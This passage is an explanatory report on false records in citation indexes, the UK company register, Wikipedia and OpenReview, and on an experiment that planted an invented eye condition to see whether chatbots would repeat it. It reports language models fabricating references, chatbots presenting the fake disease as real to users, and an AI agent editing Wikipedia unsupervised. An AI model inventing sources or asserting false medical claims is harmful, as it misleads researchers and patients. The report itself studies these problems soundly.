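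To test whether journals remove hallucinated references, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This shows that reviewers and editors seldom remove such references from papers they publish. It doesn't measure the share of all submitted hallucinated references that journals publish, because the sample contains only preprints that a journal eventually accepted.

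Some journals reject the whole manuscript instead. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), Alison Johnston, co-editor of the Review of International Political Economy, said she had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January because of fake references. Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software to publishers, told them it flags roughly ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published work. The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but its figure is compatible with Zhao's, since rejected manuscripts never enter the bioRxiv comparison.

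### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the other audit in The Lancet on May 7, 2026. They scanned 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection that were published between January 2023 and February 18, 2026. Among 97.1 million references they could verify, they found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

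Topaz's team began with a reference's identifier rather than its title. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026), which compares the two audits, describes this identifier as a PubMed number or a DOI, the permanent code that a publisher or preprint server gives a paper. Software fetched the identifier's record and compared it with the reference, and filters screened out harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. For the remaining mismatches, the software searched for the claimed title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from all four, and as an ordinary error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

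CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the checker's precision was 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it called fabricated really were. This figure does not measure how many fabrications it missed. The team validated its approach on 500 records, and Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, complained of "lacking considerable details about the methods" in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

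The rise in fabricated references is much clearer than their exact frequency. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and in the first weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, as in Zhao's data, even though the two teams used different methods. Topaz's team notes that papers written with the first widely available chatbots would have started to appear in the archive at about that time, because journals take months to publish a submission. The team adds that more active paper mills or changes in which journals the archive covers could also have contributed.

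Most affected papers (2,564 of the 2,810) had one or two fabricated references. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references in a paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Each matched the paper's narrow subject and listed real urologists as authors.

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to choose treatments. This could cause serious harm, though he gives no example of a treatment decision that changed. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, objects that the audit does not separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental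 ones.

### Why the two audits disagree

Topaz's total is about 0.004% of the references his team checked, or one in 24,000. Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central is 0.27%, or one in 370. Zhao's estimated count for August 2025 alone is twice the number Topaz's team found in more than three years of papers.

Timing explains part of the gap. Topaz's 0.004% is an average that includes 2023, when fabrications were rare, while Zhao's 0.27% covers a single recent month. CIDRAP gives Topaz's rate at the end of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of references, since Topaz's team checked about 39 per paper. Comparing similar dates reduces the gap from about sixty-fold to about twenty-fold.

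Topaz's requirement that a reference carry an identifier may explain the rest of the gap. It excluded about 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total. If Zhao's 0.27% were correct and the excluded references accounted for the whole remaining gap, about 1.1% of them would have to be fabricated, more than 80 times the rate among those checked. That rate would have to be higher still if many of the excluded references were to websites and reports, which Zhao's team left out of its calculation.

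Such a large difference is possible because a nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own. Language models do invent DOIs, but many lead nowhere. Naddaf and Quill dissect one AI-generated reference whose DOI begins exactly like those of the journal it names but belongs to no publication. A check that starts by fetching the identifier's record then has nothing to compare. Topaz's count can include a ghost reference only if its identifier belongs to a different, real paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that publishers' own software often attaches these identifiers by mistake while trying to match references. The same reader listed nine apparently invented references in a materials science paper, with authors such as "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and DOIs that do not resolve.

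Counts that do not require references to have an identifier also suggest that Topaz's count is too low. Nature's reporters and Grounded AI examined about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. The reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. Those 65 are 1.6% of the full sample, about seven times Topaz's figure for the same year, and checking more than 100 would probably have raised the percentage. Extrapolating to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 gives more than 110,000 with an invalid reference. However, the sample covers all subjects and Topaz's covers medical papers, so part of the gap could be a real difference between fields.

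In computer science, two teams confirmed suspicious references by hand. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) searched 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology.

| Count | Literature | Papers affected in 2025 | What made a paper count |
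|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's team | Medical journals | 0.22% | A fabricated title on a reference with an identifier |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, all subjects | at least 1.6% | A reference to a work nobody could find |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and security conferences | 1.61% | An untraceable work or a badly wrong title |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology conferences | 2.59% | An untraceable work or at least two wrong key details |

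These results also cast some doubt on Zhao's higher figures. Xu's team searched for the title of every reference, with or without an identifier, but its results imply that only about 0.05% of references in 2025 conference papers were invalid. Zhao's rate for arXiv is about eight times that. Leading conferences are more selective than a preprint server, but they also publish in a field where Zhao finds unusually many hallucinations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which examined the bibliographies of 50 survey papers on AI, comes closer to Zhao's rate. It found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.144%, with an uncertainty range of 0.084% to 0.247%. Automatic checks had left 326 references for closer inspection, and nearly all turned out not to be fabricated.

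Zhao's method allows for such false alarms by subtracting the rate from before ChatGPT, which works only if ordinary matching failures stayed equally common. They may not have, because catalogues take time to add new papers. A 2025 paper's references to other work from 2025 may be harder to match than a 2021 paper's references, which the team searched for years later. Chatbots also distort references to real papers. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental journal citing something close to one of his preprints, with an altered title, the wrong journal and a DOI that did not lead to his work. The authors blamed a corrupted suggestion from a language model, and the journal later corrected the reference. If a title changes enough, Zhao's software counts the reference as nonexistent, while a person who recognises the original might call it an error.

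The identifier requirement therefore probably explains much of the twenty-fold gap, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole gap. A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could randomly sample 10,000 references without identifiers from recent papers and trace each doubtful one by hand. If Zhao's rate is right and the missing identifiers account for the gap, they should find at least 110 fabrications. Until then, Topaz's 4,046 is best read as a minimum for a restricted set of references, and Zhao's 146,932 as a rough estimate for a wider one.

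### How an index creates an entry for a missing paper

A citation index collects papers, extracts their bibliographies and tries to match each reference to a paper it already holds. It then adds up the matches to produce citation counts. Indexes differ in what they do when a reference matches nothing.

From the reference alone, Google Scholar can create an entry, which it marks with the word "citation" in brackets. The entry usually has no abstract or link to a text, because Google Scholar has not indexed the paper itself. Google Scholar takes the title, authors and date from the citing papers. The entry still has a citation count, which rises each time another paper includes the same reference. Tay, whose own blog posts have such entries, notes that they are useful because many genuine works exist only in print or on sites that Google Scholar does not index.

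Tay suspects that Google Scholar waits until several papers cite a work before creating an entry. Zhao's team was less confident and designed its checks to allow for an entry created from a single citing paper.

OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match to works they hold, so a ghost reference gets no entry. Tay considers this an important safeguard for AI research tools, many of which rely on these two catalogues and follow citations from one paper to the next. It prevents a tool from reaching a page for a paper that does not exist. However, if the matching is too loose, the catalogue may wrongly count a ghost reference as a citation of a real paper with a similar title.

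Scopus and Web of Science, the main commercial indexes, keep unmatched references but show them only through little-known search features. All four alternatives to Google Scholar therefore make a nonexistent paper harder to find by accident.

### Ghost references with entries of their own

The ghost reference that ChatGPT accepted as real in Tay's test, because an article cited it, had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The people it lists as authors are real and have written on similar subjects, which made it easy to believe. Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so ChatGPT probably never accessed the entry. But people who see an entry may cite it, and their papers then appear on pages that a chatbot can read. Library software also spreads ghost references. When a reader clicks on one in an online journal, the library's system may display what looks like a catalogue record and offer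 to order a copy.

Sakai's team describes a Google Scholar entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, listed as a paper from the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The association publishes its full proceedings online, where anyone can check that they contain no such paper. Sakai and colleagues found no similar title elsewhere either, but at least two papers from 2025 cite the supposed paper.

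Sakai and colleagues caution that a ghost reference does not prove that a chatbot helped to write a paper, because an author might have copied the reference from Google Scholar without using AI. This is reasonable, but Google Scholar may instead have created the entry from a reference in one of the citing papers, and it is impossible to tell from the entry alone which came first.

Many researchers take references from the index. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of those who answered the question mainly used Google Scholar's "Cite" button to prepare references, and 41.5% of all respondents copied ready-made entries without checking them. Their audit also found sixteen conference papers that cited AugMix, a well-known paper on image recognition, under a title it never had. The wrong title apparently came from the citation button on OpenReview, the site that hosts the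 conference's papers, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations to that title. AugMix is a real paper, so this is an error and not a ghost reference, but the error spread because people trusted a registry.

It is unclear how many ghost references now have Google Scholar entries. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. That share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives. It is based on references that lead to such entries, not on a count of all false entries in Google Scholar, and it may include some genuine works that are hard to find.

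The number of affected papers also grew quickly in the field Sakai's team studied, from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. More than half of the 2025 total came from EMNLP, the last of that year's three conferences. Most of the papers contained only one or two suspicious references, so they would not have stood out to a reviewer. Hand checks confirmed only about a tenth of the papers that software had flagged. Conference organisers then began checking references themselves. Badalova and Mayr report that, before publishing the ACL's 2026 proceedings, organisers found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers. This was early enough to keep the citations out of the published record and the indexes built from it.

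### Earlier warnings about citation indexes

Researchers had noticed weaknesses in the indexes before these audits. In 2024 a Swedish team identified 139 papers on Google Scholar that appeared to contain undisclosed ChatGPT text. Google Scholar's crawlers admit documents mainly on technical criteria, so nobody had to judge the papers' quality first. Those papers existed, however dubious their contents. The later audits instead look for references to works that don't exist, so a machine-written paper passes them if all its references are real.

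Besançon and colleagues, also in 2024, described references that someone had inserted into the data a publisher sent to Crossref but that did not appear in the articles. An index that counts citations from Crossref's data would credit the cited authors, and a reader of the article would see nothing wrong. Zhao's audit took SSRN's references from Crossref, but it could not detect this method either, because an inserted reference to a real paper matches a real title.

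An article and its database record can differ because of a database fault rather than manipulation. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues), a paper for a February 2027 conference, examined references with author lists that seemed wrong in computing education papers. The most common cause, in 229 of 828 cases, was a fault in the publisher's database, while the printed article had the reference right. Often the database had dropped the "et al." that showed the author list was incomplete. An auditor who trusted the database would have blamed the authors for an error they had not made. Confirmed hallucinations were rarer, but at the field's main annual conference they rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, affecting 2.3% of the 2026 papers.

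### Ghosts older than ChatGPT

Some of the papers that cite the nonexistent paper Tay describes, which has 43 citations, are dated 2019 and 2021, before chatbots were widely used. They come from poor-quality journals whose dates may be wrong, so Tay does not consider them conclusive.

Xu and colleagues describe a 2022 paper from a leading security conference that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from the 2021 meeting of another conference, OSDI. They checked the complete OSDI proceedings and found no such paper. The citing paper appeared before ChatGPT's release, so human error seems likelier, perhaps a confused title or a paper that was expected to appear but didn't.

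Each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of the papers Xu's team checked contained an invalid citation. The share did not jump until 2025. People have long copied references without reading the works, and an influential pair of studies, which Tay cites, estimated that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. This copying could already spread ghost references before language models added many more.

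### How contamination hides from the audits

Both audits used Google Scholar as the final check on whether a doubtful paper exists, so a fabricated reference could be confirmed by the papers that cite it. Zhao's audit counted a reference as genuine if Google Scholar had a citation-only entry for it with at least three citations, or if its quoted title appeared in at least three records, including papers that merely cited it. Tay's ghost reference, which has 43 citations, would pass.

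Under this rule, a ghost reference can drop out of the count if enough papers cite it. When two papers cite the same nonexistent work, both references remain unmatched and can contribute to the excess. If a third paper then copies the reference, all three can count as genuine when the team next runs its software, which lowers the measured number of hallucinations even though the work still doesn't exist.

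Zhao and colleagues chose a threshold of three to avoid accepting an entry that existed only because of the paper they were checking. A stricter rule would have misclassified more real but obscure works as fabricated. They acknowledge that their criteria probably undercount fabricated references, and report that other thresholds gave similar trends.

Topaz's audit has a similar weakness, since it cleared any reference whose title it found in Google Scholar. Unless the team separately excluded citation-only entries, a ghost reference with its own entry would count as a real paper with the wrong identifier. This likely lowers both counts, and the error should grow as such entries accumulate, though nobody has measured its size. Slow indexing of new papers could raise Zhao's figures, so their net error is uncertain.

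Xu's team classed one citation as a ghost reference, although Zhao's rule could have classed it as real. The citation, in a 2024 security paper, is to a 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips. The article appears in Google Scholar only as a citation, and the same group of researchers cites it repeatedly. It is not in the journal's archive, and its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal's issues for that year. Xu and colleagues allowed that it might be an internal or restricted document.

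The journal's own archive was better evidence because it did not depend on anyone having cited the article. But checking such archives by hand takes a lot of work. Sixteen researchers needed about a month to review the 2,530 citations, out of 2.2 million, that Xu's software had flagged.

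## What operators find when they clean up company registers, encyclopedias and reviewer lists

An outside auditor can judge a registry entry only by what the public can see. The registry's operator also knows which account submitted the entry, what else that account submitted and who has complained, so operators can find false entries that an audit would miss. But their published figures describe their own enforcement work and are a poor guide to how much of the registry is false.

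### The British company register before 2024

Companies House, the government agency that registers UK companies, listed 5.5 million of them in March 2026. Users searched its register 16 billion times in 2025, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). For years the agency generally published the documents it received "with limited verification", as it acknowledges in *Then and now* (2025). The register came to include directors named Jesus Christ and Darth Vader.

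Lipson's *Getting Companies House in order* reports a survey of more than 1,400 members of the consumer group Which? before the reforms. In it, 29% wrongly believed that Companies House checked directors' identity documents, and just over half of those respondents had used the register to investigate a company. The website carried a small disclaimer that the agency did not verify what people filed, which a program that reads only the data fields would miss.

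The agency relied mostly on complaints to find false entries. In the year to April 2022 it received 10,387 applications to change a disputed company address, three times as many as three years earlier. Another 2,432 came from people listed as directors without their consent. Complaints can expose a stolen identity because the real owner may eventually notice, but they are much less useful for finding invented directors, because there is no real person to complain.

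### Fake banks with real registrations

On February 28, 2023, Companies House registered UBS Group AG Ltd, a company with no connection to the Swiss bank UBS. Its filing listed an individual living in France as the owner and gave its paid-up share capital as €1 billion. Tax Policy Associates' *Who's behind the fake banks on Companies House?* (2025) links the company to a series of others named after JPMorgan, Citi and other banks. All listed the same director, with small changes in the spelling of his name. He may be invented, or he may be an innocent man whose name somebody stole.

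The real UBS complained to the Company Names Tribunal, and nobody defended the case. Companies House replaced the company's name with its registration number, 14695023. The people behind it then renamed it Goldman Sachs Finance Ltd. The tribunal's order had removed the name but left the fraudsters with a working company, because registration itself creates a company. In 2024 the tribunal made 339 orders in undefended cases and heard only nine defended ones. Most of the undefended cases look like plain fraud to Tax Policy Associates, a think tank.

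Each fake bank's filing also contained a statement from a company-formation agent that the registration met the legal requirements, though apparently nobody had checked that it did. The agent told Tax Policy Associates that customers had filed through software under its licence, that its staff saw the forms only after Companies House had processed them, and that Companies House didn't check accuracy either. Tax Policy Associates considers the agent legally responsible for what it certifies.

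Other fraudsters avoid bank names and instead list their companies as banks under the register's business categories. A company needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial regulator, to put "bank" in its name, but it needs no one's permission to categorise itself as a bank. For *How criminals are setting up fake banks on Companies House* (2025), the think tank Tax Policy Associates wrote a program to find companies that categorised themselves as banks, were not regulated by the FCA, and claimed at least £10 million in cash or more than £100 million in some other balance-sheet item. It found 16 in three minutes. At least one, an administrative company in the P&O group, was innocent and had probably chosen the wrong category.

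The largest of these companies claimed £499.5 billion in cash. Several others filed accounts as dormant companies, which have no significant transactions, while reporting many millions in the bank. Those accounts contradict themselves, because that much money would normally earn interest and a company with income isn't dormant. Companies House could have checked for this contradiction using only data it already held. A more elaborate set of accounts reported a £12.5 billion turnover and an £888 million audit fee, and named an auditor who had never seen them.

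Some of these companies then got into other official records. One had claimed to hold €72 million and later, without explanation, £72 million. It obtained a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that companies need for regulated financial transactions. Finding the company in both places is decent evidence that it is registered, but not that it has the money. Lipson sensibly recommends the FCA's register as a more reliable guide to financial firms, but Tax Policy Associates found that the FCA had registered a small payments firm whose first director was a company in a network with obviously false accounts.

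Tax Policy Associates spoke to someone who lost a large sum to Avis Capital, a supposed bank claiming £58 billion of net assets, after being shown its accounts on the register. In the same investigation, it found a company claiming assets of £100 trillion, about thirty times the value of Apple.

### Eight hundred debts that disappeared

False filings can also damage the records of honest companies. When a company borrows against its property, the lender registers a charge, which is a claim on that property if the borrower doesn't repay. Once the company has repaid the loan, someone files a short form, the MR04, to mark the charge as satisfied.

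In February 2024 one account filed about 800 of these forms for 190 companies, although the debts were still outstanding. According to City A.M.'s *Hundreds of ‘erroneous’ Companies House filings reveal widespread misinformation on big firms*, 14 concerned the supermarket chain Sainsbury's, 25 Bank of Scotland and 38 the European arm of the investment bank RBC. One of the Sainsbury's forms related to a trust deed from 1969. R3's *False filings to Companies House ‘put appointments and charges at risk’* (2024) reports that a man in Northern Ireland later told The Times he had filed the forms because he believed the companies owed him money.

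The lenders kept their rights despite the false entries, because a charge stays valid in law even if the register wrongly lists it as satisfied. The danger was to people who relied on the register. For example, anyone appointing an administrator to run a failing company may first have to notify certain lenders, and omitting one could make the appointment invalid. R3, the trade body for insolvency professionals, reported no case of this happening.

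On March 4, Companies House gained the power to remove such filings without a court order. It traced everything filed from the man's account and restored the charges overnight on March 5–6, according to DLA Piper's *Resolved* (2024). The law firm warned that the agency had not confirmed it had found every false form. Tracing filings by account works well when one person uses one account, but it would have been much less effective if he had spread the same 800 forms over 800 accounts.

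### What the removal figures count

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 allowed Companies House to query or reject suspicious filings and to remove names and addresses that people had used without consent. In the first year, the agency removed or queried information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications. In one batch, which involved copies of restaurant companies, staff removed 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments.

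Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) gives several figures, including the best-known one, 151,000 company addresses removed by the end of March 2026.

| Action by Companies House | Number | Reason for the action |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a company's registered address | 151,000 | The company was misusing the address |
| Removed an officer's address | 119,000 | The information was misleading |
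| Redacted an incorporation document | 77,900 | It contained personal data used without consent |
| Removed a document | 22,900 | The information was misleading |
| Began fast-track dissolution | 920 in the past year | Someone had registered the company on a false basis |

Few company records with misused addresses are clearly synthetic. The address is usually a real place, often somebody's home, and the company using it exists in law. When Companies House removes an address, it substitutes its own, and it dissolves the company if the company doesn't provide a proper one. This doesn't always work. Tax Policy Associates describes a company whose address Companies House replaced, apparently because the company had no authority to use it. The company changed it back twice.

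The figures also depend on how thoroughly the agency searches. Suppose a register contains 500,000 misused addresses, and staff find 15% of them and remove 75,000. If they had found 30%, removals would have doubled with the same number of misused addresses on the register. Companies House had put its total at 82,600 in October 2025, and nobody can tell from the increase whether abuse was growing or the agency was working through a backlog.

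Dividing 151,000 by 5.5 million (2.7%) doesn't give the share of companies with false addresses, because the 151,000 accumulated over two years, includes companies that have since been dissolved, and excludes misused addresses that nobody has found. Companies House could estimate the share by thoroughly investigating every company in a random sample of several thousand, including those that look fine, but it has published no such estimate.

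Enforcement has also gone further against false addresses than against false accounts. A householder who gets a stranger's tax bills has good reason to complain, but invented accounts may bother nobody until an investor loses money. In the year to March 2026 the High Court closed five companies that had filed false and sometimes forged accounts showing turnovers of up to £642 million. The companies had named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without telling them. Companies House had referred the companies to the Insolvency Service, which investigates corporate misconduct, so it can use its new powers against false accounts. But five is few compared with the hundreds of dubious companies that Tax Policy Associates found with a fairly crude program.

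### Verifying the directors

Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity through the government's One Login service or an authorised firm, such as an accountant. Each person receives a private code and uses it to link the verified identity to each of their company roles. Existing directors had to supply their codes with the company's next annual confirmation statement, which spread the work over a year. The rules also cover "people with significant control", broadly those who own or control a company.

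By the end of March 2026, Companies House had issued 3.81 million identity verification codes, which it rounded up to nearly 4 million verified people when it published the report in June. At the November deadline, it switched to counting appointments. *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) gives more than 12 million appointments, but someone who directs five companies can account for five of them. The process had also led to 75,000 corrections of personal data.

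Salvador (2026) reports in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that 88.1% of live companies had complied as of November 11, and another 11.4% were on a route towards compliance or enforcement. If the total was still 5.5 million, roughly 650,000 companies had not finished. Companies House wants each of them to have complied or to be facing action by the end of March 2027.

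Some of the missing directors are surely fictitious, but that can't be assumed of all of them. In *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, Shareflo, which sells company-administration software, tries to estimate how many companies might be affected. It started with 52,397 companies that were materially late with their confirmation statements on September 1, 2026, and had not been similarly late a year before. Of these, 13,401 had caught up by September 19. In another 5,321, every director had evidently verified their identity elsewhere, so verification could not explain the delay. That left 33,675 companies with at least one director who appeared unverified.

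The number of companies between one and twelve months late rose by 138.5% in a year, while shorter delays rose only modestly, so the new requirement is a likely cause. But a company may miss the deadline because its director doesn't exist, or because a real director has forgotten about the requirement, finds the process difficult or has abandoned the business. Shareflo concedes that its analysis doesn't establish fraud at any particular company.

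In the first prosecutions, a London court convicted three directors of identity-verification offences in September 2026 and fined them between £80 and £307, according to The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026). All three were real people. Two had verified their identities late, and the third had verified his own but let an unverified colleague continue as a director. An invented director can't be brought to court, so prosecutions will always uncover more negligence by real directors than invented identities.

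Companies House publishes a director's verified status but does not yet mark directors whose verification is overdue, and in November it gave no date for when it would start. For now, anyone using the register has to check whether the verified status is missing. A program that treats the lack of a warning as a good sign would accept both overdue and verified directors.

### A verified person can file a false document

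A successful identity check supports the conclusion that a person with this name exists and completed the process, but not that the person runs the company. Tax Policy Associates has described "muppet" directors, real people, often recruited by fraudsters through Facebook, who lend their names to companies they do not control. These directors can pass the check honestly, using their own passports.

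The check doesn't cover the accounts either, so a verified director can still claim £100 trillion in assets. The man who filed the 800 debt forms was not acting as a director of the companies concerned, so verifying their directors would not have stopped him. Companies House plans to verify everyone who files a document. *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (King, January 2026) gave November 2026 as the earliest date, but the August update of Companies House's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* puts it no earlier than November 2027. That would make someone like him easier to trace and probably deter some people, but the forms could still be false.

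Between October 2025 and March 2026, Companies House could not be sure that a filing came from a company's own representative. A user who logged in to its website, asked to file for another company and then pressed the browser's "back" button a few times would reach that company's private dashboard. *Companies House flaw exposed five million directors and enabled company hijacking* (Neidle, 2026) describes how a corporate-services provider demonstrated the flaw by submitting a change to a company Neidle owned, with his permission. The website issued a submission number and emailed the confirmation to the provider. Three days later the change had not appeared, possibly because Companies House had blocked it.

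Companies House closed the filing service on the day it learned of the flaw. It confirmed that a logged-in user could have filed accounts or changed directors on another company's record, but said it had no reports of anyone doing so. The flaw dated from a system update in October, a month before identity verification became compulsory, so it was present during the first months of mandatory checks on directors' identities.

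Identity verification also has gaps in coverage. In June 2026 Spotlight on Corruption noted that the government had set no timetable for verifying limited partnerships or companies that serve as directors of other companies. Companies House has begun using AI to look for anomalies in its data, and in September it joined a shared database of fraud cases (Liang, 2026, *Companies House gains access to UK’s National Fraud Database*). These checks can test a filing's contents, which identity verification does not, as well as its author's identity.

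The reforms could lead more people to assume that Companies House has checked information when it hasn't. In 2023, 29% of Which? members thought it checked identity documents, which was wrong then but would be largely right today. In a February 2026 survey for the agency, 86% of businesses agreed that the reforms would make its data easier to trust. That is reasonable for directors' identities, but trusting a company's balance sheet for the same reason would be much the same mistake as the Which? members made.

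None of these investigations and official reports documents a false company entry misleading an AI system. The known victim of Avis Capital was a person who had seen its accounts. False entries clearly could reach AI systems, since the register's data are free and easy for software to read, but the evidence so far concerns the entries the register accepted and the harm to people who read them.

### Wikipedia checks after publication

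Most edits to Wikipedia appear immediately, and volunteers review them afterwards. In 2016, Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec studied how well this process caught hoax articles. Volunteers caught about 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of first reviewing them, but around 1% lasted for more than a year, and some of those gathered many links from other websites. The toaster hoax about Alan MacMasters similarly survived for a decade. The study could include only hoaxes that had been exposed, so the true survival rate must be at least somewhat higher.

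Language models have made plausible articles much easier to write. In their 2024 paper *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff estimated how many Wikipedia articles were written this way. They adjusted two detection programs to flag only 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, then ran them on newly created pages. The programs flagged more than 5% of the new English articles and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. The excess over 1% is good evidence that people were using language models. It doesn't show how many of the articles were false, and it covers only new pages, which are a tiny part of the encyclopedia.

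Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps university students write for Wikipedia, checked the sources cited in articles that its participants had written and a detector had flagged. Only about 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that did not exist. More than two-thirds contained claims that their cited sources, though real, did not support. Students on a supervised course may not be typical editors, but if the pattern holds more widely, a program that only checks whether each source exists would miss most of the problem.

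Translation can cause the same problem. In one project, contributors used language models to translate articles from one language edition to another, and the results included invented content. Readers would have had little reason to suspect this, because a translated article usually keeps the original's genuine references, and an invented sentence can appear next to one.

In March 2026 volunteers had to deal with an AI agent that was editing without human supervision. That month English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with limited exceptions for copy-editing and translation. Volunteers can now remove a machine-written article without disproving every sentence. But they often cannot establish how an article was written, and the rule does not cover hoaxes written by people, such as the MacMasters article.

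None of these measurements applies to Wikidata, the related database that stores facts as short structured statements, such as a person's date of birth. Wikidata has almost no prose for programs that recognise machine-written text to analyse. An invented date looks like a real one, so a reviewer has to check it against a source.

### Fake reviewers with genuine university addresses

Many AI conferences organise peer review through OpenReview, which keeps profiles of potential reviewers. Conferences need thousands of reviewers and can't know them all personally, so a dishonest author can create a profile for a fake expert, get it assigned to their own paper, and write a favourable review.

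OpenReview's staff found 94 fake identities, which Nihar Shah, Melisa Bok and colleagues described in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025). All but two had verified email addresses at reputable universities. The addresses worked and the people behind the profiles controlled them, so they gave the site no obvious warning.

To verify an email address, a website typically sends it a link. Clicking the link proves that the user can read mail sent there. The website then treats the user as the researcher named in the profile, on the assumption that the university gives addresses only to its own people and only in their own names. If any university that OpenReview trusts lets former students keep their accounts, allows users to choose extra addresses under other names or fails to notice a stolen password, OpenReview will still accept the address.

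Companies House now similarly depends on outside firms to verify identities. By the end of March 2026, outside firms had verified 783,000 people, and the agency had suspended 74 authorised firms and ended the authorisation of 56. The suspensions show that it supervises the firms to some extent, but not whether any of those suspended had approved a false identity. OpenReview has less leverage because it could not realistically suspend a major university.

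Nearly all honest reviewers also have a university address, so the 94 cases don't make one suspicious. Nor do they show how many fake reviewers there are, because staff found these profiles only when something else about them looked wrong. A fraudster who kept a consistent publication record and reviewed only a few papers might never have attracted attention. A stronger check would be to write to the named researcher at an address the applicant did not choose, such as one printed in an older paper, and ask whether the new profile is theirs.

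## Experiments: do AI systems repeat records that were planted?

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, an investigator usually can't tell whether the claim came from a source or the model made it up. Experimenters who invent a claim and choose where to put it can trace it much more easily. If they also run a comparison without the planted text, they can measure how much difference the text made. Most such experiments use private document collections in a laboratory. One exception used a public repository of research papers and an invented eye condition called bixonimania.

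### An invented eye condition

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. In early 2024 she and her team invented a condition in which too much blue light turns the eyelids pink. They described it in two blog posts on Medium, where anyone can publish, and in two papers on a preprint server supported by the publisher MDPI.

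| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | The first blog post appears |
| April 13, 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes the condition as real |
| April 15, 2024 | The preprint server receives the first paper |
| April 26, 2024 | The server publishes the first paper |
| April 27, 2024 | The search assistant Perplexity says how common the condition is |
| May 6, 2024 | The server publishes the second paper |
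| November 27, 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes a study that mentions the condition |
| March 30, 2026 | Cureus retracts the study |
| April 7, 2026 | Nature reports on the experiment |
| April 10, 2026 | The server withdraws the second paper |

The team left many clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up" three times. It thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery" and sorts patients into skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types.

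Someone who read only the abstracts would have seen far fewer warnings. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports in its abstract a rate of roughly 1 case in 90,000 people and a program that detects the condition with 92% accuracy. The abstract's clearest mistake is to call light of 500–700 nanometres blue, when those wavelengths run from green to red. The second paper's abstract mentions "fifty participants", and only the main text calls them "fifty made-up individuals". A chatbot that retrieved only a passage or two could have received none of the jokes. That partly excuses the chatbots but makes the result more worrying, because a real fraudster wouldn't include jokes.

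Smithsonian magazine reports that in April 2024 Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it.

### What the chatbots had read

Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* dates Copilot's answer, one of the earliest, to April 13, two days before the preprint server received the first paper. If that date is right, the answer can't have come from the server and probably came from one of the blog posts.

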